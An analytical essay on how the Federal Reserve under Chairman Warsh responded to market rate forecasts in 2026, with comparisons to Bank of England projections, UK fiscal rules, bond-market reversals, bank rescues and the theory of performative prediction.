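Yields on US government bonds rose by 25 to 30 basis points between the Federal Reserve's June and July meetings. Chairman Warsh welcomed this, saying that prices had reacted to economic news as it arrived, that reduced guidance may have helped, and that traders were learning to "play the ball, not the referee" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

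The Federal Reserve's own staff explained the rise differently. According to the July minutes, they thought it partly reflected investors' reaction to Fed communications, which investors had found more restrictive than expected, while the economic outlook had changed little.

Other officials had told traders what to watch. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, had said the committee could hold rates if core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, stayed at 0.2% a month for the rest of the year. Christopher Waller had also tied any rate rise to persistent inflation. The asset manager PIMCO thought such remarks made a July rise unlikely, because recent inflation had been surprisingly low.

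Before the meeting, futures implied about a one-in-three chance of a rise in July, and traders had fully priced in a quarter-point rise by September. But the median respondent to the New York Fed's survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027, and a cut in early 2028. A risk premium may explain part of the gap. Futures also reflect the average of possible outcomes, while survey respondents usually give the most likely one, and in July the risks were mainly towards higher rates, which pulls the average above the most likely outcome.

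On 29 July the committee voted 9–3 to leave rates unchanged. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who run the Federal Reserve Banks of Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas, wanted a quarter-point rise. A one-in-three chance of a quarter-point rise equals an expected rise of about 8 basis points, so the hold was a mild surprise.

The market reaction was larger than the surprise. Pringle (2026) reported in *The Fed did exactly what Wall Street was expecting* that the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 5.2%, a level last reached in 2007, and the ten-year yield rose above 4.65%. Two-year yields, which depend mostly on what the Fed will do soon, fell because an early rate rise now looked less likely. Thirty-year yields depend much more on inflation over the coming decades, and PIMCO noted that the inflation rate implied by bond prices had risen along with long-term yields.

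In Stein and Sunderam's model, a central bank calms the bond market by raising its rate less than it would like. In July 2026, doing less appears instead to have alarmed bond investors, because they doubted that the Fed would bring inflation down. A committee that dislikes jumps in long-term yields may therefore have a reason to raise rates when inflation is high.

Alex Wolf, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, told Pringle that investors had begun to question whether the Fed would deliver the rate rises they had priced in, because Warsh seemed content to let higher yields do some of the tightening. The minutes give this some support, as various officials thought financial conditions had already tightened, partly because markets expected the committee to raise rates soon. Expectations of a rise had reduced the need for one, much as expectations of a taper may have done in 2013.

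A reporter asked Warsh whether he worried about surprising markets in September, when they were clearly pricing in a rise. Warsh said that the Fed would not be "constrained by market prices", according to Hoffman's *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee*.

### August and September: strong hints, then a rise

On 19 August the US Treasury unexpectedly announced a buyback programme, in which the government buys some of its own bonds from investors before they are due. The extra demand should raise bond prices and so lower yields. But according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, market commentators cited uncertainty about the programme as one reason yields kept rising.

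In a speech at Jackson Hole on 28 August, Warsh refused to commit to a reaction function, saying that economists do not understand the economy well enough to write one down. But he gave his most detailed account yet of inflation. On the Fed's preferred measure, prices had risen by 3.7% over 12 months, and at an annual rate of 4.1% over the latest six months. Over the past year, 54% of the goods and services in the index had gone up by more than 3%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. He said the summer's figures had been better than expected but did not show that the underlying trend had meaningfully improved. The committee had work to do, he said, unless it was confident that inflation was falling towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed".

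Warsh joked that nobody should call his outline of the speech forward guidance, but analysts treated much of the speech as forward guidance. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Warsh raises stakes for Fed's next meeting* that some saw strong hints of a September rate rise. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Warsh was setting himself up for awkward questions if the rise did not come. The speech had thus made a delay harder to explain, even though it gave no date. Ten-year yields barely moved, which some analysts took as a sign that investors now had more faith in the Fed to control inflation.

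By the meeting of 15–16 September, investors had come to put high odds on a quarter-point rate rise. The Federal Reserve's minutes attribute the shift partly to the Fed's communications and partly to inflation data. Yields on two- to ten-year bonds had risen about another 35 basis points since July. The committee voted 12–0 to raise its target range to 3.75–4%.

### Did markets push the Fed into the September rise?

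The economist Robin Brooks has made the main case that they did. *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that a market "tantrum" after the July decision led to the Treasury's buyback announcement, Warsh's tougher tone at Jackson Hole and then the unanimous rise. Brooks says he predicted the change of tone. In a December post with the same title (Brooks, 2026), he explains that the rise in long-term yields seemed to leave Warsh no other choice. Nikolai Roussanov, a finance professor at the Wharton School, similarly told Pringle two days after the July meeting that Warsh would at some point have to establish his credibility, probably through actions.

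The inflation figures give this account some support, because they hardly changed between the two meetings. In July, Fed staff estimated that prices had risen by 3.7% over the 12 months to June, or 3.3% without food and energy. In September, their estimates for the 12 months to August were 3.8% and 3.4%. A difference of a tenth of a point does not explain why nine members who voted to wait in July all voted to raise rates seven weeks later.

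Other data had changed more. The unemployment rate had fallen from 4.2% to 4.1%, and hiring had slowed in June but picked up notably in August. Energy prices were rising again. According to Brooks, Warsh gave three reasons for the rate rise at his September press conference: growth had been stronger than expected, inflation had not fallen fast enough, and oil prices were going up after an attack on a Saudi pipeline.

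The committee also may not have needed worse inflation data to change its decision. According to the Federal Reserve's July minutes, many officials already thought a rise would probably be necessary if inflation did not decline, and by September it had not. This is good evidence that the committee based its decision on data, because the officials stated this condition before the July sell-off began.

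Traders had also fully priced in a rate rise by September before the July meeting, so one was predictable without the sell-off. The Fed was only one cause of the sell-off. Investors were also worried about oil, and companies were borrowing heavily to build AI data centres, which left less money for government bonds. The September minutes describe longer-term inflation expectations as stable, which is evidence against a collapse of confidence in the Fed.

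Even if Brooks is right, the market pressure came from long-term yields, not from the odds of a September rise. A central bank might respond to a jump in yields because the jump shows that investors fear inflation, or because it threatens the bond market. The bank could do so even if nobody had published any odds, so its response would not be accommodation.

The conditions were right for officials to accommodate market expectations. All 19 supported the rise, but many described it as insurance in case inflation proved stubborn, according to MarketWatch's *Fed's minutes show no appetite for a series of interest-rate hikes* (2026). The economic case may have been fairly close for those officials. If traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise at 90%, holding rates would have surprised them by 22.5 basis points, while raising rates would have surprised them by only 2.5. An undecided official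 could easily have let that difference decide their vote.

But the Fed had helped to create those odds, most obviously at Jackson Hole. Most likely, the committee was already leaning towards a rise if inflation did not improve, the summer's data did not change that, and Warsh let traders know. The July sell-off may well have made his message blunter. There is no direct evidence that the odds changed any votes.

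### October and December: old minutes become new guidance

The Fed had given no guidance about its next meeting, so traders took their guidance from the September minutes, published on 7 October. The minutes showed that most officials expected another rate rise before the end of the year (Barrett, 2026, *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end*), but that there was little appetite for a series of rises. The odds of an October rise sank that day, while traders still priced in a rise in December (Ruberry, 2026, *US Fed minutes show bank is unlikely to hike rates in October*).

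A week later, new figures showed that US consumer prices had risen by 3.7% over the 12 months to September, up from 3.4% in August. Yet by 27 October futures had priced in only three basis points of tightening for the next day's decision, or about a 12% chance of a quarter-point rise. Brooks was surprised that traders were so relaxed, but thought it clear that the Fed would not raise rates "given where market pricing is". Brooks reasoned as if the Fed would not go against the market's forecast.

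The committee left rates unchanged on 28 October by 10 votes to 2. Hammack and Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, voted for a rise, as EconoTimes' *Fed’s 10-2 Rate Hold Keeps December Hike Expectations in Focus* (2026) reported. Inflation was higher than when the committee raised rates in September, so the decision is hard to explain by inflation data alone. It fits accommodation better, but it also fits a committee that had planned one more rise in 2026 and was in no hurry.

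Officials had other reasons to wait. Warsh said that day that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since the September rise (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Brooks pointed to growing concern that AI was a bubble, and suggested that the Fed wanted to avoid attention just before the midterm elections.

Unlike the June and July statements, the October statement also included a sentence about the future. In it, the committee said that more information would help it decide on the right policy to return inflation to 2% in a timely way, according to Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). This is much vaguer than the guidance of the 2010s because it gives neither a direction nor a date.

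The odds of a December rise were 86% on the morning of the October decision and about 95% by late November. Brooks recounts that in early December President Trump said Warsh had phoned to tell him the economy was in great shape and the Fed would therefore raise rates. If the account is accurate, the chair revealed a decision during the blackout and before the committee had met. But this can't explain the odds, which were already about as high two weeks earlier.

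By 6 December Brooks expected a quarter-point rise on the 9th, despite weak employment figures and his own belief that it would be a mistake. Outsiders would learn little from a rise about whether the Fed accommodates market expectations, because data and signalling could explain it equally well. They would learn much more if the Fed waited. In July, September and October, the Fed did what traders thought most likely, so it has yet to show that it will ignore market prices when they imply that one outcome is almost certain.

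### Have market prices become more useful?

Jan Hatzius, the chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, thinks Warsh's plan cannot work. Traders in short-term interest rates price what they think the Fed will do, not what it should do. If the Fed tells them less, Hatzius argues, they will still try to predict it, but with worse information. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh told Wall Street he’d be sharing less*, reports three further concerns from Hatzius's note. Traders may ignore data the Fed considers important, causing policy to fall behind the economy. They may overreact to a single report or remark and price in changes that never come. And they may pay too much attention to whichever officials speak loudest and most often.

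Events since June mostly support Hatzius's main point. In both the July and September minutes, Fed staff attributed the rise in yields partly to the Fed's communications. Traders also drew conclusions from the dots, Williams and Waller, the Jackson Hole speech and the October release of old minutes. Removing official guidance seems to have made them search harder for unofficial guidance. There is less sign so far that this misled them, and PIMCO, which took Williams and Waller seriously, was right about July.

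Hatzius's argument is weaker for the other prices that interest Warsh. Commodity prices and the cost of corporate credit depend partly on the Fed, but also on supply, demand and the risk of default. A central bank can therefore learn from them even if it learns only about itself from futures prices.

But these prices are hard to interpret even without guidance. When the 30-year yield passed 5.2% in July, investors might have been worried about inflation, oil or corporate borrowing. They might also have wanted compensation for not knowing what the Fed would do. Roussanov told Pringle that the loss of guidance had added to uncertainty and so pushed up long-term yields, which would mean that Warsh had removed one distortion from the price but added another.

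The Federal Reserve's July minutes illustrate the difficulty, with two quite different explanations for the same move in bond prices. Those prices implied much lower near-term inflation after the June meeting than before it. Investors who spoke to the New York Fed attributed the drop partly to the committee's strong resolve. Fed staff thought it was largely technical, caused by the delay with which inflation-linked bonds adjust to consumer prices.

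Defenders of the change say it is too early to judge. Warsh conceded in July that the reduction in guidance "requires some transition", Hoffman reported. Wolf saw no reason to panic, since investors were also coping with the war and a new chair. Henry Wu, a bond strategist at Alpine Macro, told Pringle that Warsh had managed to stay quiet about future rises while reaffirming the inflation target. Paul Donovan of UBS was more critical, noting that the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan had left rates unchanged in the same week as the Fed without causing a similar sell-off.

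Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor at the Wharton School, takes a middle position that seems the most persuasive. He thinks central bankers can legitimately give less forward guidance but must still explain the economic framework behind their decisions, which he thought Warsh had failed to do in July. Traders who are given such an explanation learn which facts matter but must still judge those facts for themselves, whereas guidance lets them stop thinking about the economy because they already know which decision to expect. Warsh took a step in this direction in his Jackson Hole speech by setting out how he reads inflation and what would satisfy him. But traders used the speech mainly to predict the September meeting, which suggests that it is hard to explain a framework without hinting at a decision when that decision is less than three weeks away.

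Warsh has appointed a task force on the Fed's communications, and in June he hoped it would finish by the end of the year. Its review covers the dot plot, press conferences, minutes and transcripts. On the present schedule, the transcript of the September 2026 meeting will come out in early 2032. If the Fed stops publishing transcripts, outsiders will lose their best chance to learn whether anyone at that meeting argued for a rate rise because the market expected one.

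## Which other policy decisions respond to forecasts?

When a rate-setting committee accommodates traders' forecast, it makes that forecast more likely to come true. Other policymakers also respond to forecasts, or to prices that contain forecasts, but their response usually makes the forecast less likely to come true. This is true of central banks that build their inflation projections on market prices, finance ministers who must satisfy fiscal rules, governments facing a bond sell-off, and regulators deciding whether to rescue a bank.

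### Inflation projections built on the market's rate path

A central bank can't forecast inflation two years ahead without assuming something about its own future policy rate. Until 2004 the Bank of England mainly assumed that its rate would not change. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) shows how the resulting forecast could undermine this assumption. In February 2004 the Bank projected that with its rate held at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target after two years and then keep rising. Anyone who believed this projection would have expected the Bank to raise its rate before long, and so had no reason to believe the rate would stay at 4%.

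In August 2004 the Bank of England switched to basing its forecasts on the path of interest rates that markets expected. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) reports that the European Central Bank does the same. Central banks like this method partly because they don't have to reveal their own plans for rates.

But the projection still gives traders a strong hint. Suppose markets expect the policy rate to rise to 4.75%, and the bank projects that if rates follow that path, inflation will be 1.8% in two years, below its 2% target. If each percentage point on the path lowers inflation by 0.4 points, the path is about half a point too high, and a rate near 4.25% would hit the target. The committee hasn't mentioned its next decision, but traders can infer that it expects to raise rates by less than they had thought. A projection of exactly 2% would effectively endorse the market path,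 and the committee would then have to explain any departure from it.

A missed target shows that the path is wrong, but not which path would be right. In this example, rates could be half a point lower throughout, or a full point lower for about half the time. Woodford considers this a basic weakness of the method, because the market supplies only one path and the bank still needs a principle for choosing another. Feeding a fixed path into an economic model also assumes that the bank would stick to it whatever happened to inflation. In models where people look ahead, this can leave inflation undetermined, which is a form of the circularity problem.

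The market path has also been a poor forecast of the Bank's decisions. Coroneo notes that in 2010 and 2011 traders expected rate rises that never came, and that in the years before 2025 they repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank set. These errors make the Bank's projections less reliable. Not all of them show poor judgement by traders, though, because a path will also look wrong afterwards if the Bank persuaded traders to abandon it.

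Events can quickly make this kind of signal out of date, as they did in early 2026. In January, markets expected two cuts in the Bank's policy rate by the end of the year. In February, the committee voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 3.75%, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026). LiveSquawk's *BoE On Hold As Narrow Vote Brings A March Ease Into Play* reported that the Bank projected inflation of 1.7% in 2027, which suggested room for the cuts traders had priced in and perhaps more. The war in the Middle East began later that month and pushed up energy prices. In November, the Bank raised its rate to 4%.

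Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He recommended placing less emphasis on the forecast that assumes interest rates will follow the path markets expect, and more on alternative scenarios, which could show how policy would respond to events. He did not recommend that the committee publish its own rate forecasts, a step he called highly "consequential". Coroneo cites some evidence that a central bank's previously announced rate paths may influence its later decisions, which is a reason for caution.

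The Bank of England now gives traders a more direct comparison, between the market path for interest rates and several rules for setting them. In late October 2026, market prices implied a policy rate of about 4.8% by the following July, while Oxford Economics expected only 4.25% by February, according to EconoTimes' *UK Economists See Bank of England Rate Path Below Market Pricing* (2026). In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, the rules applied to its central projection gave rates similar to the market's in the near term and "somewhat lower" ones after that. The Bank added that the committee does not follow these rules mechanically, but traders could reasonably conclude that they had priced in too many rises.

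### Budgets that have to pass a forecast

In the UK, an official forecast determines whether a budget meets the government's own rules. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent watchdog, forecasts tax revenue and spending over five years. The main rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending, which excludes investment, in 2029–30. The chancellor, the finance minister, reads the OBR's forecast while writing the budget and can change taxes or spending until the forecast meets the rule.

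The budget of 28 October 2026 met this rule by a margin of £15 billion, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). On 18 September the OBR had sent the Treasury a forecast that included no new measures. A week later the Treasury replied with a draft package, and the OBR returned a new forecast that allowed for it. They continued these exchanges until 22 October, so the published forecast included the chancellor's response to the earlier versions. The OBR can see the measures and add them to its forecast before publication, whereas Woodford's central bank and traders could keep adjusting to each other without ever settling.

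A forecast that the chancellor will miss the fiscal rule usually leads the chancellor to act, which makes the forecast wrong. In March 2025 the OBR expected the chancellor to meet the rule with only £9.9 billion to spare. Before that November's budget the IFS, a research institute that studies the public finances, called the OBR's productivity forecast "a crucial determinant" of how much the chancellor would have to raise taxes or cut spending. It estimated that a cut of 0.1 percentage points a year to forecast productivity growth would add about £7 billion to borrowing in 2029–30, so a cut of 0.2 points would have added more than the £9.9 billion margin.

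The OBR lowered its productivity forecast, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced tax rises worth £26.1 billion a year by 2029–30. That raised her margin against the fiscal rule to £21.7 billion, according to OBR figures in FXStreet's *UK's OBR* (2025). However, the OBR later disclosed that its forecast before any new measures had still met the rule by £4.2 billion, because higher wages and prices had increased expected tax revenue. The productivity forecast therefore explains only part of the tax rises, which also funded extra spending and increased the margin.

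A year later her successor, John Healey, let the margin shrink. Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) reports a fall of more than £8 billion. In *Hitting the buffers* (2026), the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, had advised him to rebuild the margin to at least £20 billion. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) explains that the government preferred to use part of its margin rather than impose broad tax rises on households and businesses under pressure. A worse forecast seems to force a chancellor to act mainly when it threatens to turn the margin negative.

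Judging the government's fiscal rule by whether a forecast meets it gives great weight to small differences that mean little statistically. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimates that a £15 billion margin gives the government a 56% chance of meeting the rule, and that a 60% chance would require about £25 billion. At that rate, moving from £1 billion below the line to £1 billion above it improves the chance by less than one percentage point, but changes the forecast from missing the rule to meeting it. Since 2010, the median difference between the OBR's forecast and the actual result three years later has been £34 billion.

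The rule also encourages governments to promise future restraint. The measures in the October 2026 budget directly increase borrowing by £8 billion in the first year and £4 billion in the second, but reduce it by £4 billion in 2029–30, the year the rule tests. The OBR notes that since 2022 governments have repeatedly delayed plans to reduce borrowing, partly by choice and partly because of economic shocks. The chancellor's response can therefore make even the published forecast too optimistic, if later chancellors abandon the tax rises and spending cuts it includes.

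Market forecasts of the policy rate also affect the budget, because the OBR uses them to estimate the interest on government debt. It calculates that if both the expected policy rate and the yields on gilts (UK government bonds) were one percentage point higher, annual borrowing would eventually rise by £16 billion, slightly more than the whole margin. If the chancellor then raised taxes, households would spend less and the Bank of England would have less reason to raise rates, so traders' forecast of higher rates would have helped to prevent them. If traders had overestimated future rates, the chancellor would have raised taxes because of their mistake.

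### Governments that reversed course after bond sell-offs

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then the UK's chancellor, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% the day before the announcement to more than 5% on 28 September. As gilt prices fell, pension funds that had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts had to sell some to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England began emergency purchases of gilts on 28 September.

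Kwarteng soon dropped his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax, calling it a distraction. On 14 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed him and let a planned rise in corporation tax go ahead. She said that parts of the budget had gone "further and faster than markets were expecting" and that the government had to reassure markets of its fiscal discipline. Three days later the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts. He said that governments could not control markets but could give certainty about the public finances.

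President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave different reasons for pausing many US tariffs in April 2025. Trump had announced the tariffs on 2 April, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4% on 4 April to about 4.5% early on 9 April. That afternoon he suspended the higher country-specific tariffs for 90 days, except those on China, which he increased. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy". Bessent said that the pause had been the strategy all along and that more than 75 countries wanted to negotiate.

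Trump's remark is good evidence that he had noticed the sell-off, but not that he would have kept the tariffs without it. The British case is clearer because Truss cited the market reaction as a reason for changing course.

Bond prices can influence a government because higher yields make new borrowing more expensive, whether or not investors are right about the policy. Prices can also inform the government's decisions, because investors may have noticed a danger that ministers missed. A published forecast or an opinion poll could supply the same information without raising borrowing costs.

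These influences lead to different responses when the government learns why yields have risen. If yields rose only because a fund was forced to sell, the rise contains no news about the policy, and a government looking for information should ignore it. A government worried about borrowing costs still has a problem, but it could try to lower yields directly and leave its policy alone, as the US Treasury attempted with its buybacks in August 2026.

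Gábor Pintér of the Bank of England later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in UK gilt prices. Ministers therefore had reason to give the fall less weight as a judgement on their tax cuts. It was harder for them to ignore the trouble at pension funds and the mortgage lenders withdrawing their offers. Truss's statement is more consistent with a government responding to these problems than with one that had learned something new about tax policy.

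The sell-off reflected a forecast of the borrowing and inflation that would follow if the government kept to its plans. That forecast no longer applied once the government abandoned the plans, and gilt yields fell sharply on the day of Hunt's announcement. The US reversal was less complete. Share prices rose 9.5% on the day of the pause, but ten-year yields ended the week at about 4.5%, and very high tariffs on China remained in place.

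Investors can also forecast a policy reversal. On 13 October 2022, the day before Truss announced her change of course, gilt prices rose on reports that it was coming. Investors were buying because they expected the government to drop some of its tax cuts, and prices would probably have fallen again if it had not. Ministers could have mistaken the rise for a sign that markets had accepted the tax cuts.

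### How an expected rescue hides the need for one

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem in general. In its model, traders know how healthy a firm is, and a decision-maker who knows less tries to learn from the price of the firm's securities. The decision-maker can take a corrective action that raises the firm's value but is costly to the decision-maker. For example, a regulator can help a troubled bank, or a board can replace a poor chief executive.

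A regulator might want to rescue a bank if its shares would be worth less than $50 without help. A rescue would add $20 to their value. Traders know what the shares would be worth without help and what the regulator wants to do, so they include the expected rescue in the price.

| Value without a rescue | Would the regulator want to rescue the bank? | Share price if traders expect this |
|---|---|---|
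| $25 | Yes | $45 |
| $40 | Yes | $60 |
| $60 | No | $60 |
| $80 | No | $80 |

At any price between $50 and $70, the regulator can't tell whether the bank is healthy or is weak and about to be rescued.

A simple rule does not help, because it can make traders wrong whether or not they expect a rescue. Suppose the regulator promises to rescue any bank whose shares trade below $55, and a bank's shares are worth $40 without a rescue and $60 with one. If traders expect a rescue, they will pay $60, which is above the threshold, so the regulator does not step in. If they expect no rescue, they will pay only $40, and the regulator steps in.

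If the regulator has no other information, the model has no equilibrium. The regulator would have to treat two banks with the same price the same way, but then their shares would differ in value and therefore in price. If every bank had a different price, the regulator could identify the weak ones and rescue them, and some banks would again have the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would lose money.

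The regulator's own information can solve the problem. In the example, two banks with the same share price always differ by $20 in what they would be worth without help. Suppose that bank inspections let the regulator estimate this value to within $8. If the two banks are worth $40 and $60, the estimate will be between $32 and $48 for the first and between $52 and $68 for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the regulator can use the price to narrow the choice to two banks and the estimate to pick the right one. If the estimates could be wrong by $12, the ranges would overlap between $48 and $52, and the regulator would sometimes be unable to tell the banks apart. To always tell them apart, the regulator needs estimates with an error of less than $10, half of what the rescue adds. A regulator that cuts back on inspections to save money, and watches the market instead, may therefore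 be unable to interpret the prices it sees.

Even a regulator whose estimates are just good enough can make mistakes, because share values, unlike in this example, do not move one for one with a bank's health. If traders think the regulator may rescue some banks that do not need help, those banks' share prices rise. Banks with the same price are then closer together in health and harder to distinguish, so the regulator does rescue some of them unnecessarily. If the regulator watches the price of certain kinds of debt instead of shares, it can make the opposite mistake and leave some weak banks without help.

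The price is misleading only because the rescue raises it. Suppose the regulator instead closed weak banks and sold their assets cheaply to repay depositors, lowering the value of their shares by $20. If investors expected this, a bank worth $40 would trade at $20 while every healthy bank would trade above $50, so the expectation would make weak banks easier to identify.

Some evidence suggests that bank securities behave as the model assumes. Bond and colleagues cite research on US banks which found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose when those banks did unexpectedly badly in official examinations. Investors apparently expected supervisors to force improvements. Other studies they cite found that debt prices were only weakly related to a bank's risk when government support was more likely. These results support the idea that expected help can hide a bank's weakness, but do not show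 how often this has misled a regulator.

Bond and colleagues consider several remedies. The regulator could watch both share and debt prices, or publish its own estimate before trading begins. Either would prevent the mistaken rescues and refusals that arise when the regulator's information is moderately good, but neither would be enough if that information was poor.

Another remedy is a prediction market on the rescue. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $60 and a rescue would add $20 to their value. If a contract that pays $1 after a rescue trades at $1, traders expect a rescue, and the shares would be worth $40 without it. If the contract trades at zero, traders expect no rescue, and the shares are worth $60 without help. The regulator can subtract the expected effect of its own action from the share price, even if its inspections reveal very little. This requires well-informed traders in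 both markets, but the prospect of a rescue reduces their reward for research.

The odds of a policy decision can help policymakers interpret market moves, even though they contain no direct information about which decision is right. For example, a contract on whether Truss would abandon her tax cuts could have helped ministers judge how much of the recovery in gilts on 13 October depended on her doing so.

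## When does a forecast of a policy decision help bring it about?

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make the prediction less accurate. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a rate-setting committee dislikes surprising traders, the published odds of a rate rise work like the video prediction, because higher odds make a rise more likely.

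A performative forecast can still be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a correct forecast as one that is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the event's probability after publication. A forecast of 60% is self-consistent if publishing it makes the true chance 60%, but too low if publishing it makes the true chance 70%.

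### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change people's behavior and therefore the outcome. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that make themselves come true.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They proved that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

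A published forecast of a yes-or-no event can match the event's true chance even if publishing it changes that chance. Suppose the chance of a rate rise is 30% if the published forecast is zero and 80% if it is 100%. The true chance is above the forecast at the bottom of the scale and below it at the top. If the true chance never jumps as the forecast goes up, it must equal the forecast somewhere in between.

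This proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people respond to forecasts, including how much they believe them. The proof also applies less widely than it seems to. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

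There may also be no correct forecast if policymakers' response changes abruptly once the forecast passes some level. After the Reserve Bank of Australia held rates in July 2025, Luci Ellis suggested that a cut could have looked as though the market had forced it. Suppose a board that worries about this cuts rates with a probability of 95% if the published odds of a cut are 90% or lower, but only 60% if they are higher. No published odds would then match the actual probability of a cut, because any odds up to 90% would be too low and any above 90% would be too high.

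*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that even then a forecaster could build a good record by randomizing. The forecaster could publish 90% before six meetings in seven, chosen at random, and 90.1% before the other one. The board would cut rates at 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, which averages 90%. Every forecast would be wrong, but an observer who treated 90% and 90.1% as the same forecast would see no error. Perdomo also proved that a forecaster can learn such a strategy from past outcomes without knowing in advance how people respond. But halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts, which is slow at eight Fed meetings a year.

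Machine learning researchers largely ignored the problem until 2020, when Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction". They studied a model that is repeatedly retrained on outcomes its earlier predictions influenced. They proved that, under certain conditions, successive versions of the model converge if this influence is weak enough. The strength of the influence also matters for forecasts of rate decisions.

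### A committee that reads the odds

Suppose that a committee is choosing between no change and a quarter-point rise. Let p be the published probability of a rise, and let x be the committee's private leaning, which is positive if it would raise rates when ignoring the market. The committee raises rates if

x + λ(2p − 1) > 0

The term 2p − 1 is 1 if traders are certain of a rise, −1 if they are certain of no change, and 0 if the odds are even. The number λ, which is unrelated to the λ in Woodford's example, measures how much the odds influence the committee. It is positive if the committee wants to avoid surprises.

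Outsiders can't see x. From the economic data, they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between m − 1 and m + 1. The chance of a rise is the share of this range in which the committee would raise rates:

chance of a rise = (1 + m + λ(2p − 1)) / 2

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the true chance is 0 or 1, respectively. Between those limits, raising the published probability by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 10λ percentage points, so λ is the feedback strength.

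A forecast is self-consistent if p equals the chance of a rise. Solving for p gives

p = 1/2 + m / (2(1 − λ))

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the self-consistent forecasts when the data lean slightly towards a rise, with m = 0.1.

| Feedback strength (λ) | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0.25 (unstable) and 1 |

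With no feedback, the chance of a rise is 55% whatever anyone publishes. With λ at 0.5, publishing 55% raises the chance to 57.5%, because the published odds slightly favour a rise. Publishing 57.5% raises it to 58.75%. Each revision adds half as much as the one before, and the forecast settles at 60%.

When λ is 0.8, the first revision raises the forecast from 55% to 59%, and the forecast eventually settles at 75%. The feedback increases the forecast's distance from even odds fivefold, from 5 points to 25, with no change in the economic data. The forecast takes 14 revisions to come within a point of its final value, compared with three when λ is 0.5, so a market that has had little time to adjust may be some way from a self-consistent price.

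When λ reaches 0.9, the self-consistent forecast reaches 100%. It remains the only self-consistent forecast until λ passes 1.1, when others become possible too. At 1.2, traders who are certain of a rise push the committee by 1.2 towards raising rates. Its own leaning against a rise is at most 0.9, so it always raises them. If traders are certain of no change, they push it by 1.2 the other way. Its leaning in favour of a rise is at most 1.1, so it never raises them. The same economic data can therefore lead to either decision, depending on which forecast traders hold.

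The third forecast, 25%, is also self-consistent, but a small error would lead traders away from it. If they publish 26%, the true chance is 26.2%, so they have reason to go higher, and if they publish 24%, the true chance is 23.8%, so they have reason to go lower. Each revision widens the gap from 25% by a fifth. Traders who started from 55%, which would be the correct forecast if there were no feedback, would reach 100% after six revisions.

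Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that in general there is only one self-consistent forecast if the feedback strength is below 1 everywhere. In one of their examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Publishing 50% makes the true chance 47.6%, and publishing 70% makes it 71.8%, so repeated revisions would move the forecast away from 60% and towards 10% or 90%. It would stop short of certainty because readers respond less near the ends of the scale. Traders' odds on a rate decision could likewise reinforce themselves without reaching 100%.

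Palacio-Vera reaches a related conclusion about groups in which everyone does what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. If everyone in such a group believes a public forecast, it can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

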